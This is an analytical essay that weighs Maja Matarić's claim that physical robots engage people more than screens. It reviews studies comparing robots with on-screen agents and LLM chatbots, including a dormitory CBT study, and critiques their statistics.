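# Maja Matarić on why physical robots engage people more than screens

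## What Matarić claims and why a body might matter

Maja Matarić is a roboticist at the University of Southern California (USC) who builds robots that coach and encourage people. Since the mid-2000s, she and her students have studied whether such a robot needs a body or whether a character on a screen would work as well. She believes the body matters a great deal. Screens are cheaper, and most people already own one, so anyone planning to put robots in homes or clinics has reason to ask whether she is right.

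Matarić's field is socially assistive robotics. Feil-Seifer and Matarić (2005), in *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics*, distinguished socially assistive robots from two other kinds. Contact assistive robots help people through physical contact, and social interactive robots entertain them. Socially assistive robots give practical help through social interaction. Nash (2018), in *Socially Assistive Robots with Maja Matarić*, gives the examples of a robot that helps a child on the autism spectrum connect with other children and one that motivates a stroke patient to keep up an exercise routine.

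Matarić thinks such patients most need help with motivation. In *Personalizing Interactions*, a late 2024 interview in Communications of the ACM, she said that stroke rehabilitation is hard because the exercises are boring, repetitive and remind people that they are unwell, not because it is hard to work out how to do them. A machine that gives no physical help can still be useful if it gets someone to keep exercising.

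Matarić has a stake in whether robots engage people more than screens do. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists her as founding director of the Interaction Lab, which she has run since 1995, and as a principal scientist at Google DeepMind since August 2023, on sabbatical from USC. It also lists her as a co-founder in 2016 of Embodied, a robot company that has since closed, where she was chief science officer until November 2018. A person who sells robots has a commercial interest in finding that they are more engaging than screens, and several of the studies on this question come from her own lab. These are reasons to examine the study designs closely and to give weight to results from other groups.

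### The claim and its limits

In the interview, Matarić said that physical embodiment, meaning a body present in the same space as the user, is "fundamental to improving both engagement and outcomes", and that agents on screens compare "largely unfavorably". The view predates today's chatbots. An Inverse article about her work from around 2017 described contact through a screen as effective, but less so than physical presence.

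People may engage with a program, enjoying it and using it daily, without getting any better. In the interview, Matarić describes a study in which a chatbot and a robot delivered the same therapy in college dormitories. Students used both, but by her account only the robot's users became measurably less distressed.

Matarić told Communications of the ACM that screen agents can do useful things, and that her claim is about hard cases, such as teaching new skills to children with autism or helping people with anxiety and depression regulate their emotions, rather than keeping someone absorbed in a video game. Wessling (2024), in *Maja Matarić’s work with socially assistive robotics earns her the Athena Lecturer*, quotes her as saying that none of her work has ever claimed robots will be better than humans, and that a world with properly trained and rewarded human carers would not need robots.

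Matarić said in the interview that these interventions work because they are personalized, which requires the agent to find out what someone needs on a given day. This complicates the case for bodies, because personalization is mostly a matter of software, which a phone can also run. A study can show that the body matters only if the robot and screen versions have the same words and the same ability to adapt, and a difference still remains.

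### What the hypothesis is, and what "screen" means

Researchers call the underlying idea the embodiment hypothesis. In *The role of physical embodiment in human-robot interaction* (2006), Wainer, Feil-Seifer, Matarić and colleagues proposed that "physical embodiment has a measurable effect on performance and perception of social interactions". Performance is how well people do at the task, and perception is what they think of the agent and of the encounter.

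This hypothesis is much weaker than the claim in her interview. It doesn't specify the direction of the difference, so a robot that people found more irritating than its animated version would confirm it. It doesn't specify the size either, so a measurable difference too small to matter to any patient would still count. Evidence for the hypothesis is therefore not necessarily evidence that bodies are "fundamental" to helping people.

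A second difficulty is that "screen" covers several different things. Wainer, Feil-Seifer and colleagues (2007) saw this early. They had 21 people work on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with a robot as coach. They compared a physical robot with a simulated one, and separately compared a robot in the room with a telepresent robot, which is a real robot somewhere else that the user sees over live video. Chatbots are another alternative, and each alternative lacks a different feature of the robot in the room.

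| Alternative to a robot in the room | What the user keeps | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Telepresent robot | A real machine with the same face, movements and voice | The shared space |
| On-screen agent (animated or simulated) | A face, gaze, gestures and a voice | The shared space and the real body |
| Voice chatbot | Speech | Anything to look at |
| Text chatbot | Words | The voice as well |

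Comparing a robot in the room with the same robot on video is the cleanest test of presence, because almost nothing else changes. Comparing a talking robot with a text chatbot is the least clean, because if the robot does better, the cause could be its body, face, voice or novelty. The literature does not always separate these factors. Mutlu (2021), in *The virtual and the physical*, groups voice assistants with animated characters as "virtual embodiments". He also cites an earlier review which found that the effects of a robot on video are closer to those of an animated character than to those of a robot in the room. If that is right, being physically present matters more than being a robot.

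### What a body could add

A robot that only talks to people and encourages them doesn't need a body to handle objects, as a factory robot does. In *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) therefore ask when and why anyone should use a robot instead of a virtual agent, which is simpler and cheaper. They review 65 experiments, most of which favored the physical robot, and explain that a body is a means of communication. On this view, fingers that move independently are useful because the robot can gesture with them, even if it never picks anything up.

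Gaze is the best-studied of these channels. People infer attention from the direction of someone's eyes, head and body. A speaker may look away to keep their turn, or glance at an object to show which one they mean. A listener who looks away now and then can put the speaker at ease. Deng and colleagues cite experiments in which well-timed gaze helped people remember more and work together more efficiently.

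Gestures of the hands, arms and head can also depict the thing under discussion, mark the rhythm of speech, link related remarks or simply point. Posture changes more slowly and gives clues to attitude and status, as when someone stands with hands on hips. A robot can only adopt the poses its joints allow, so a gesture that works on one machine may be impossible on another. A smile at the right moment signals understanding, but a badly timed one can make the agent seem creepy.

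An animated character can also use gaze, gesture, posture and facial expression. Deng and colleagues note that virtual agents and robots share these cues and that the cues transfer from one to the other. Animation may even do them better, since an animator can raise an eyebrow in a few frames, while a robot builder has to add a motor. The cues are a good reason to expect an agent with a visible body to beat a text chatbot, but they give little reason to expect a robot to beat a well-made character on a screen. The case for a *physical* body therefore has to rest mainly on what a screen cannot supply.

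Distance may be one reason a body matters. People manage how close they stand to robots, as they do with one another. Mutlu describes an experiment in which a robot made more eye contact with people as they approached it, and only those who disliked the robot kept further away. A person facing a character on a screen stays at a roughly fixed reading distance. But a robot can adjust the distance itself only if it can move around, and many socially assistive robots sit on a table.

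Touch is another thing a screen cannot offer. A person's touch can comfort someone, signal trust or hold their attention. But most of the evidence Deng and colleagues give for these effects comes from people touching people, and Nash describes the help that socially assistive robots give as "non-contact", so touch probably explains little of what Matarić's field has found so far.

The remaining possible reason is that a robot shares the user's space. A robot on the kitchen table can turn toward the pill bottle next to it, and the user can follow its gaze to a real object. People also fit the robot into their routines at home. Mutlu describes Minnie, a tabletop robot that listens to middle schoolers read. Its designers expected children to sit at a table with the book between them and the robot. Children who liked reading on the couch propped Minnie up there with a pillow, and those who read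 on the floor moved it there. But a tablet would have fit in the same places, and only a direct comparison could show whether the children would have treated it the same way.

Many researchers connect these strands through social presence, the user's sense of being with another social being. They propose that a body increases social presence, which increases engagement and rapport and so improves results. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which physical agents produced more social presence than virtual ones. They also accept that these effects matter only for some jobs, since an information kiosk needs little rapport and therefore no body, while a companion in the home depends on rapport. I worry, as psychologists often do about such terms, that "social presence" may be a new name for the effect and not an explanation of it.

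Reporting a strong sense of company is close to reporting engagement, so a questionnaire may not separate the two well.

### Two frames of mind

Mutlu, who co-wrote the 2019 review with Matarić, proposes that virtual and physical agents put people in different frames of mind, and he thinks that asking which is better is the wrong question. In front of a screen, he suggests, users behave as if they were at a play. It is scripted, their own part is limited, and they can feel strongly about events because they know that nothing in it can hurt them. People facing a physical robot wonder what it is and what it wants, as a hunter-gatherer might with an unfamiliar animal.

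Mutlu's most vivid evidence comes from a hospital where a delivery robot called Tug drove itself through the corridors. One worker complained that staff stood aside for patients but Tug "just barrels right on." Another was angry after being clipped by it. Nobody has to step out of the way of an animated character. Mutlu concludes that people see a robot as an independent agent with its own goals, which enters their space and may demand a response, whereas they can begin and end an encounter with a virtual character as they please. Tug is an extreme case, since a small robot that stays on a desk is far less able to intrude on people.

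Mutlu also draws on two experiments about looking away during conversation. The researchers studied video of 24 pairs of people, modeled when they averted their eyes, and gave the same timing to an animated character in one experiment and a robot in the other. In both, well-timed aversions helped the agent hold the floor and made it seem more purposeful. The timing made only the robot seem more thoughtful, and people disclosed more only to the character. He interprets this to mean that people credit a robot with a mind of its own, and do not confide in a stranger they have yet to trust.

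This is thin support because the two experiments were separate and the agents differed in more than physical presence. The character had moving eyes and a constant smile, while the robot had no working mouth and could only turn its head. Mutlu points out these problems himself and offers the theory as something to test.

If he is right, Matarić wants robots to do jobs that are better suited to virtual agents. He recommends physical robots as collaborators and assistants in daily life, but virtual agents as counselors, instructors and coaches. He makes an exception for instruction that takes place in the user's own surroundings and is spread over the day, which reduces the conflict. A robot kept in a student's room that prompts a short exercise each evening fits that exception fairly well, but one that delivers an hour of counseling in a clinic does not.

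### A body people can afford

Few people can buy such a robot, whatever benefit a body adds. Matarić told Communications of the ACM that robots for this purpose have to be affordable, safe and accessible, and that the consumer market offered none that were. She blamed the funding, saying that investors want robots that handle objects because they want to automate manufacturing. Among public funders, she said, the National Science Foundation has a tiny budget for such work, and the National Institutes of Health rarely pay for this technology.

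Her lab's answer is a cheap robot that people build themselves. It is based on Blossom, from Guy Hoffman's lab at Cornell University. Matarić's group redesigned the structure for 3D printing, which made it much cheaper, and added patterns for a skin that the builder can sew or crochet. The design is open source, and the robot costs about $230 to build. Matarić intends it for high school and college students, among others.

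Even at that price, the robot competes with the tablet its user may already own. Matarić recalled an older participant in one of her studies who thought the robot was cute but wanted to know why it couldn't do as much as an iPad.

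## Robots compared with characters on a screen

Matarić's lab first tested the embodiment hypothesis with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. In a pilot with 12 people, Wainer, Feil-Seifer and Shell (2006) compared a robot in the room with a telepresent robot and a simulated one. The robot was a Pioneer 2DX, a wheeled machine that looks more like a car than a person, so a humanlike appearance can't explain the results. People rated the three versions differently on how attentive they seemed and how enjoyable they made the task. In *Embodiment and Human-Robot Interaction* (2007), Wainer, Feil-Seifer and colleagues reported that 21 people found the robot in the room more appealing and perceptive than the alternatives. A larger pool of 32 rated it the most helpful, watchful and enjoyable of the three.

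These are all impressions. The researchers also set out to measure how well people did at the puzzle, but the abstracts of the two papers mention no difference in performance. Deng and colleagues nevertheless list both experiments as favoring the robot on performance, without giving figures. With so few people, the experiments could have reliably detected only a very large difference.

### An exercise coach for older adults

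Fasola and Matarić (2013) reported a longer and better controlled test in *Socially Assistive Robot Exercise Coach*. Their robot, Bandit, had an expressive face and a humanoid torso mounted on a wheeled base. It led older adults in "chair aerobics" by demonstrating arm movements, following the user's arms through a camera, correcting mistakes and praising successes. The study compared Bandit with a computer simulation of the same robot on a flat-panel display, so the two conditions differed in little besides the physical body.

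The 33 participants were aged 68 to 88, and 27 of them were women. Sixteen exercised with the robot and 17 with the simulation. Each person had five 20-minute sessions over two weeks, and the groups swapped coaches for the fifth. Fasola and Matarić compared the ratings the groups gave after the fourth session, once the novelty had some time to wear off.

| Average rating after four sessions (1 to 10) | Robot | Simulation | Statistically significant |
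|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable | 7.51 | 6.00 | Yes |
| Useful | 8.14 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Helpful | 8.11 | 6.26 | Yes |
| Social presence | 7.88 | 6.47 | Yes |
| Intelligent | 8.17 | 6.76 | No |
| Good companion | 7.48 | 6.23 | No |
| Good exercise partner | 7.18 | 5.76 | No |

The gap in enjoyment is about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. The robot scored higher on every measure, though on three of them the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

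After the swap, the results depended on which version people had used first. People who had started with the simulation were impressed by the robot, and their ratings of usefulness rose from 6.19 to 7.51. People who had started with the robot barely lowered their ratings for the simulation. They rated it slightly more helpful than the robot (8.28 against 8.11), and only their rating of social presence fell significantly, from 7.88 to 6.98. Fasola and Matarić suspect that impressions from the earlier sessions carried over. If they are right, a program might be able to start with a robot and switch to a screen later with little loss, which would be a cheaper way to use the robot.

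When asked to choose directly, 27 of the 33 people preferred exercising with the robot, 25 would choose it from then on, and 22 thought it was better at motivating them. The researchers repeated the study with 33 young adults and got broadly the same results.

In another experiment in the same chapter, 13 older adults exercised with the physical robot, which spoke to them in two styles. In one, it praised them, joked, used their names and reassured them when they failed. In the other, it gave only instructions and corrections. Eleven of the 13 (85%) would choose the friendlier style in future, compared with the 76% who would choose the robot over its simulation. The groups were small and made up of different people, so the comparison is rough. Still, friendly talk seems to have affected people's preferences about as much as a physical body did, though only the body raised social presence.

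None of this shows that people exercised more or better with the robot, because the chapter reports exercise performance only for sessions with the physical robot (the robot group's fourth session and the simulation group's fifth). In the main exercise game, people completed a movement in 2.54 seconds on average and never failed one. They did about 108 exercises per session across all the games. These figures show that older adults can follow a robot coach.

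Deng and colleagues list the study as neutral on performance. They suggest that the robot's role as a peer may have inspired too little confidence, but they rate its role 8 in their own table, on a scale from 1 (subordinate) to 9 (superior). The exercises may simply have been easy enough for people to do well with either coach.

In *Comparing the Effects of Social Robots and Virtual Agents on Exercising Motivation*, Schneider and Kummert compared how long people held plank exercises with a robot that exercised alongside them and with virtual partners. People lasted longer with the robot. But the robot data came from 95 people at the researchers' own university in Germany, while the data on virtual partners came from another team's study of 120 American students. The two studies also used different exercises and characters.

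Schneider and Kummert's correction for these differences makes the comparison less fair. Everyone did the exercises alone and then did a second round, most of them with a partner. The score was the second-round time minus the first-round time. The American students had held the exercises for about 7.8 seconds less in the first round, so Schneider and Kummert added that amount to the first-round times of those with partners. If they left the second-round times unchanged, this lowers the virtual partners' score by about 7.8 seconds, which favors the robot. They say someone needs to repeat the comparison with the same exercises and a virtual version of the same robot.

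### Counting the results of 65 experiments

Deng and colleagues reviewed 65 experiments published between 2003 and 2017 and sorted them by whether the physical robot did better than the alternative. Combining perception and performance, they classed 63.1% as solely positive for the robot, 15.4% as mixed but mostly positive, 15.4% as neutral, 1.5% as mixed but mostly negative and 4.6% as solely negative.

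On perception alone, results favored the robot in 43 of 57 experiments, were neutral in 7 and went against it in 7. On performance, they favored the robot in 37 experiments, were neutral in 12 and went against it in 3. The review gives those 37 as 71.15% of 57 experiments, but its own counts add up to 52, and 37 is 71.15% of 52. Its results table also marks 13 of the 65 experiments as having no measure of performance, which leaves 52.

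The experiments are mixed, so their support for Matarić is weaker than it looks. Twenty-four of them had fewer than 30 participants, and many did not compare a robot with its own image. One compared Honda's humanoid ASIMO with Peedy, a cartoon parrot from Microsoft, and another compared a robotic cat with a voice alone. A robot could do better in such comparisons because people prefer its looks or because the alternative has no face.

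Some of the 65 entries may also share participants. One paper supplies three entries with 59 participants each, and another supplies three with 72 each. All six are positive on both perception and performance, but they are not six independent results if each paper used the same people for its three entries.

The review's advice to give a body to companions but not to information kiosks rests on one experiment with 42 adults, by Segura and colleagues, rather than on all 65 experiments. Segura and colleagues also thought a virtual agent was enough for tasks in which people must reveal personal details. Some of the jobs Matarić cares about most therefore fit both the case for a body and the case for a virtual agent. Helping an anxious student, for instance, takes a good relationship but also requires the student to talk about private things.

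### Counting compared with pooling

Deng and colleagues counted how many experiments favored the robot. They weighted every experiment equally, however many people took part and however large the difference was. A study by Tapus, Tapus and Matarić with three older adults therefore counts as a full positive result. The largest experiment in the review, with 457 participants, compared an information kiosk that had a physical arm with one whose arm appeared on a screen. It counts as a single mixed result, because people performed better with the physical arm but viewed it less favorably.

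A meta-analysis pools the results instead. Researchers convert each result to a common scale, such as a correlation between having a physical body and the rating people gave. They then take an average in which larger studies count for more:

average = (sum of each study's correlation × its sample size) ÷ (total sample size)

Counting studies can make the evidence for robots look stronger than pooling their results does. Suppose one study of 10 people finds a correlation of 0.7 in the robot's favor and another of 190 people finds none. The count is one win and one draw, but the average weighted by sample size is (0.7 × 10 + 0 × 190) ÷ 200, or 0.035, which is close to zero.

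Counting studies can also hide a real difference. A small study may have too few people to tell the difference from chance, and it is then counted as neutral. Pooling several such studies can reveal an effect that none of them could establish alone. Deng and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They warn that many of these studies may have been too small to detect effects reliably, and that experiments of this kind usually show whether a feature matters but not how much.

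Neither method can account for unpublished results. If researchers tend not to publish experiments in which the robot made no difference, both the count and the average will overstate the advantage of robots.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, a 2025 paper by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, pooled the results of 34 studies. Each study measured the same outcome for a physical robot and for a virtual version of a similar robot, shown on a screen or in virtual reality. Physical and virtual robots did not differ significantly in anthropomorphism (how far people see the robot as humanlike), social presence or engagement (defined as the user's intent to maintain a connection with the robot during a task).

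| Outcome | Studies pooled | People | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | 642 | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.15 |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 |

The negative signs appear to mean that virtual robots scored lower. A confidence interval is the range of average effects that fits the data reasonably well, and all three include zero. Esterwood and colleagues conclude that virtual robots are "viable alternatives" to physical ones in research.

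That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Failing to find a difference does not establish equivalence. Establishing it would require intervals narrow enough to rule out any meaningful difference, and only the interval for anthropomorphism comes close. The interval for social presence runs from a large advantage for the robot to a modest one for the virtual version. The meta-analysis covers 34 studies, but each average is based on only 9 to 11 of them.

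The results also varied a great deal from study to study. Esterwood and colleagues estimate that something other than chance accounts for 79% of the variation between studies for social presence, 75% for engagement and 64% for anthropomorphism. A body may help in some settings and do nothing, or even harm, in others, in which case the average describes few settings well. The researchers make this point too, and call for research into when a body matters.

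The same team took up that question in a paper in Science Robotics. Hindi (2026), in *Do robots need bodies?*, reports their argument that researchers should ask when, where and for whom a virtual robot is a valid stand-in. A physical robot may be essential for studying handovers, movement through a room or physical danger, while a virtual one may be enough for studying speech, persuasion and social signals. Lionel Robert, a co-author, adds that "we really do not know yet". The paper is an argument about how to do the research, so it adds no new results to those of the meta-analysis.

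If Robert's guess is right, it is a problem for Matarić's view, because a socially assistive robot does most of its work through speech and encouragement. But his team is asking a somewhat different question, which is whether researchers can learn about robots by showing people virtual ones. Someone in a laboratory may judge a simulated robot as if it were the real one, but might still ignore a simulated coach at home after a week.

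### Why the reviews disagree

Esterwood and colleagues say that their findings directly contradict the 2019 review, and they partly do. If physical bodies made no difference, robots would win significantly by chance in only one or two of 57 experiments, or somewhat more if researchers tested many measures. Deng and colleagues counted 43 wins on perception. Either bodies matter in many settings, or something else biased the results toward robots.

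Unequal comparisons could explain some of the tilt toward physical robots. Esterwood and colleagues left out studies in which the virtual robot was drastically different from the physical one, so they would have excluded a comparison between ASIMO and a parrot. Some of the tilt could also arise because studies that found no advantage for physical robots went unpublished. The meta-analysis found little sign of publication bias, but tests for it are weak with only about ten studies.

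The measures also differ. The review's "perception" category includes enjoyment, usefulness and liking, among other things, while the meta-analysis covers three outcomes. The older adults in the exercise study found the robot more useful and more enjoyable, and an average for anthropomorphism measures neither. The meta-analysis also leaves out task performance, so it cannot contradict the review's 37 positive results for that measure.

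It is less clear whether observed behavior and questionnaires give different results. For engagement, Esterwood and colleagues analyzed the two separately and found no significant difference between robots and on-screen characters on either. They cite an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues in which physical robots did better on objective measures but not on people's own reports. But Deng and colleagues suspect that a physical body affects people's opinions more than their performance, and the exercise study fits their view better. Differences in tasks may explain the disagreement, but neither review has enough comparable studies of each task to tell.

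### What Matarić could reply

Matarić could fairly answer that the meta-analysis doesn't refute her claim. She compares robots with characters on a screen, not in virtual reality, and in the studies that used screens the average correlation for social presence was −0.25. That is equivalent to an effect size of about 0.5, a medium effect, and the negative sign appears to favor the robot. The interval, from −0.57 to 0.04, only just includes zero. The participants also averaged about 30 years old, while she works largely with children, older people and patients.

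She could also point to experiments that measured what people did. In *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, Leyzberg, Spaulding and colleagues (2012) had 100 people in five groups solve four logic puzzles on a computer. Three groups got short strategy lessons that software picked to suit each person's weaknesses. One of these groups got the lessons from a small yellow robot called Keepon, another from a video of the robot, and the third from its voice alone. The fourth group had the robot in the room but got lessons picked at random, and the fifth got no lessons.

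The fourth puzzle was the first one turned on its side, so it measured how much people had learned. Those with the robot in the room improved their time by 5.8 minutes, compared with 3.9 for the video and 3.4 for the voice. This result measures performance, comes from a lab other than Matarić's, and compares the robot with a video of the same robot, but it is not strong. Each group had only about 20 people, and the difference from the video only just reached statistical significance. The groups' average solving times also suggest that the advantage over the video was about one minute, rather than the two minutes implied by the improvement figures. Schneider and Kummert also mention later studies of language teaching in which people learned no more from a physical robot than from a virtual one.

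The tutoring experiment also lets us compare the effect of a robot's physical presence with the effect of tailored lessons. On the last puzzle, people given tailored lessons took an average of 7.6 minutes with the robot in the room, 8.7 minutes with the lessons on video, and 9.1 minutes with only a voice. People given randomly chosen lessons with the robot in the room took 10.3 minutes, longer than all three groups with tailored lessons.

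## Robots compared with chatbots built on language models

Matarić told her interviewer that robots work better than screens, and gave as an example a comparison between her robot and a chatbot. Both ran on the same large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can hold an open-ended conversation. Using the same model keeps the quality of the conversation roughly equal, though the robot differs from a text chatbot in more than its body.

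### The dormitory study

Matarić and her students ran the experiment in university dormitories. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2024) describes it, and a journal published the final version of the paper in 2026. Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, partly through exercises at home. Many patients skip these exercises. The researchers wanted to know whether a robot would make the exercises work better and keep people doing them.

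The researchers recruited 42 students and screened out anyone with moderately severe or severe depression. Four dropped out, which left 14 students with a robot, 12 with a text chatbot and 12 with ordinary CBT worksheets on a web page. The lab had only 15 robots, which limited the size of the study. The students had to do an exercise every day for eight days and could then do as many or as few as they liked for another seven. Everyone received $150 and daily reminders, however little they did in the second week.

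The robot was Blossom, the kit robot from Matarić's lab, in a gray crocheted cover. Its head rose and fell as if it were breathing while it waited, and tilted from side to side while it spoke. The robot and the chatbot had the same instructions and both used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now far behind current ones. All the students typed their answers on a computer, partly because the speech recognition software the team tested worked poorly with accents. The robot's users had the same website as the chatbot's users, but the robot sat next to the screen and read each reply aloud before the text appeared.

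Students rated their general psychological distress on a 45-item questionnaire on days 1, 8 and 15, and their anxiety before and after every session.

| Result | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress on day 1 | 67.4 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
| Average fall in distress by day 15 | 8.8 | about 1.7 | 17.8 |
| Was the fall statistically significant? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Required days (of 8) on which anxiety fell significantly during the session | 5 | 2 | 0 |
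| Anxiety after a session, compared with worksheets | 6.3 lower | 6.7 lower | |
| Optional days used (of 7) | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

Matarić told Communications of the ACM that only the robot's users became measurably less distressed. That is accurate for the robot and the chatbot, but she left out the worksheets, whose users reduced their distress by twice as much as the robot's users did. The effect size (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes) was 1.22 for worksheets and 0.60 for the robot. A worksheet has no body and cannot hold a conversation, so neither feature was necessary for students to feel better.

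The robot looks best on anxiety during single sessions, but the number of days with significant results is a crude measure. Whether a day's result is significant depends on the size of the group and how anxious its members were beforehand, as well as on how much the session helped. Some of the daily figures are also inconsistent. On day 2, the robot group's averages before and after the session differ by 5.9 points, but the reported confidence interval is centered on a fall of about 12.5.

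Kian and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model, which is a better test because it uses all 297 sessions, accounts for repeated sessions by the same person, and adjusts for how anxious people were beforehand. In this model, the robot and the chatbot did about equally well. Both left students of average anxiety 6 to 7 points less anxious than the worksheets did, with the chatbot ahead by half a point. Their lead over the worksheets was larger for more anxious students and disappeared for those about 15 points less anxious than average.

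The students' behavior in the study didn't show more engagement with the robot. Those with the chatbot chose to use it on more of the optional days than those with the robot did, though the difference was not statistically significant. The robot's sessions were not significantly longer and did not contain significantly more words. In interviews, students spoke more favorably of the robot. Several chatbot users missed any social connection, and one said, "There is nobody there." Students called the robot fun and cute, and some said that seeing it on the desk reminded them to do the exercises.

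### Whether the body made the difference

Distress fell significantly in the robot group but not in the chatbot group. This doesn't establish that the robot worked better than the chatbot, because each test compared a group only with itself two weeks earlier. One group's change can be statistically significant and the other's not, even if the two changed by similar amounts, especially when the groups are small. The right test would compare the two changes directly, and Kian and colleagues do not report that test for distress.

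Their published intervals allow a rough calculation. The robot group's distress fell by 8.8 points with a standard error of about 3.9, and the chatbot group's by 1.7 with a standard error of about 5.9. (The standard error measures how far an average could be off by chance.)

difference = 8.8 − 1.7 = 7.1

standard error of the difference = √(3.9² + 5.9²) ≈ 7.1

The difference is about as large as its standard error, and researchers usually want it to be about twice that size. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8 points in the chatbot's favor to 22 in the robot's. The robot may well have helped more than the chatbot, but the estimate is too imprecise to confirm it. The clearest difference in the study, calculated the same way, is between the worksheets and the chatbot. The worksheets did better by about 16 points, with a standard error of about 7.

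The study was too small to settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 16 ÷ d² people in each. For a medium effect of 0.5, that is 64 people per group. Groups of 14 and 12 give the same chance only if the true effect is about 1.1, which is very large.

The robot group was also more anxious before the session on day 1, averaging 66.4 for anxiety against the chatbot group's 46.8, a statistically significant difference. Students with the robot said they had been nervous about using it. Kian and colleagues accept that the robot's good results within sessions could mean either that it was better at calming people or that it made them anxious at the start and the anxiety then wore off.

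For distress, the researchers argue that the groups' starting scores did not differ significantly and so are unlikely to explain the results. I think they dismiss this explanation too quickly. The chatbot group started almost 14 points lower than the robot group, which is twice the difference that needs explaining. With so few people, a gap that large can easily be statistically insignificant and still matter. People with high scores have more room to improve, and their scores tend to drift back toward the average even without treatment. After two weeks, the chatbot group was still less distressed, scoring about 52 against the robot group's 58.6. Random assignment would have meant that any such starting gap was due to chance, but the researchers say only that they "assigned" students to groups.

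Only the robot spoke, so hearing the replies may have helped more than having a robot in the room. The researchers left the chatbot silent because they thought a voice with no body would seem unnatural in a chat window. They acknowledge that they therefore can't isolate the effect of the body, and suggest adding a talking chatbot or an on-screen character next time.

The researchers were surprised that the chatbot did so poorly, since earlier studies had found that chatbots can relieve symptoms. They attribute the result to the chatbot having neither the worksheets' clinical track record nor the robot's physical presence. The content of the exercises may also have differed. Two clinicians read about a tenth of the transcripts and found that the model began close to the set exercise but often moved away from it to explain something or respond to what the student had raised. Good therapists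 do this too, but students with worksheets may have had more practice at the exercises as a result.

The age of the model also limits how well the study's results apply to a choice between a robot and a chatbot today. Users of both complained that GPT-3.5 gave generic advice, ended conversations too soon and forgot earlier sessions, but in the interviews the robot's users were much less critical of these faults. If a body mainly makes people more forgiving of a model's faults, the robot's advantage should shrink as models improve. A better model might instead make the robot more useful by giving it better things to say.

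Kian and colleagues call their study exploratory and say that 15 days is too short to separate lasting benefit from novelty. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025) examines how much the students revealed about themselves in the same sessions.

### A larger study without a chatbot

Matarić's lab has since tested a newer version of the robot on many more people. In *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026) had 103 students with at least mild anxiety do three CBT exercises in one laboratory session. Blossom spoke and moved while a website showed the instructions and collected typed answers. One exercise was a conversation with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and the others were activities such as guided breathing or muscle relaxation.

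Stress, anxiety and negative mood all fell by more than 1.2 standard deviations over the session. These are very large changes, but every participant had the robot. People may have relaxed because of the exercises, because they got used to the room, or because they had answered the same questions four times. The researchers acknowledge this, claim no distinct effect of the robot's body, and call for a comparison with the website alone.

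They also lent the robot to four students for six weeks. All four had technical problems, though they liked the robot and found the website easy to use. One said she mostly looked at the computer while typing, and was unsure whether she was dealing with Blossom or the website. In the laboratory, people often asked to speak to the robot instead of typing. The same problem may have affected the dormitory study, where students also typed everything into a web page. If so, the robot's body had less chance to make a difference than if students had been able to talk to the robot.

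### Other comparisons using the same model

A few experiments outside Matarić's lab have compared talking to a language model with and without a robot body, while keeping the model the same. In an early one, *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Lee and Mutlu, 2024), 32 people used a version of GPT-3.5 in three ways. They typed to it, spoke to it through a humanoid robot called Pepper, and spoke to the same Pepper hidden behind a screen, which was a good control for the effect of the voice. Each person did one kind of task in all three ways: learning to make a café drink, haggling over second-hand goods, choosing what to pack for a trip, or making up a story.

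People were more satisfied with the text version than with the hidden robot, and marginally more satisfied with it than with the visible one. Their ratings of the three versions for likeability and intelligence did not differ significantly. Technical failures explain much of the dissatisfaction, since both spoken versions misheard people or interrupted them. But the visible robot failed less often than the hidden one. It lowered its arms and tilted its head when it had finished speaking, so people knew when to talk. These signals are a practical benefit of a visible body, although a character on a screen could give them too.

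People's preferences depended on the task. Six of those learning to make a drink preferred the robot, and several liked being able to ask questions while their hands were busy. In the storytelling task, four people were uncomfortable with the robot watching them as they tried to think, and some felt they had to answer immediately. CBT homework resembles both tasks in some ways, because a student may want encouragement to start an exercise and then time alone to work out what they think.

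The recent result that most favors Matarić's view comes from the University of Cambridge. In *Social Robotics for Disabled Students*, Markelius, Doğan and colleagues (2026) had 31 disabled students use the robot Pepper and an Amazon Echo Dot, a small smart speaker. Both ran the same program, which combined scripted lines with replies from GPT-4. In one task the agent helped students find out about lecture recordings, and in the other it talked through a personal difficulty with them. The students felt that the robot understood them better than the speaker did. Both devices talked, so having a voice can't explain the difference, though the difference between the two voices might. Each conversation lasted only about five minutes, and feeling understood doesn't necessarily mean that the students got better.

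In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage. Sixty people read about a fictional young woman in trouble, then discussed her with either the robot Pepper or a talking chatbot on a laptop, both running GPT-4o. Participants then said how many hours they would volunteer to help her. Each agent had a warm and a neutral version, and across both versions the offers averaged 3.7 hours for the robot and 3.8 for the chatbot. Trust, social presence and perceived empathy did not differ significantly either. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, because each of the four groups had only 15 people and the published statistics fit an analysis of 30 people rather than 60.

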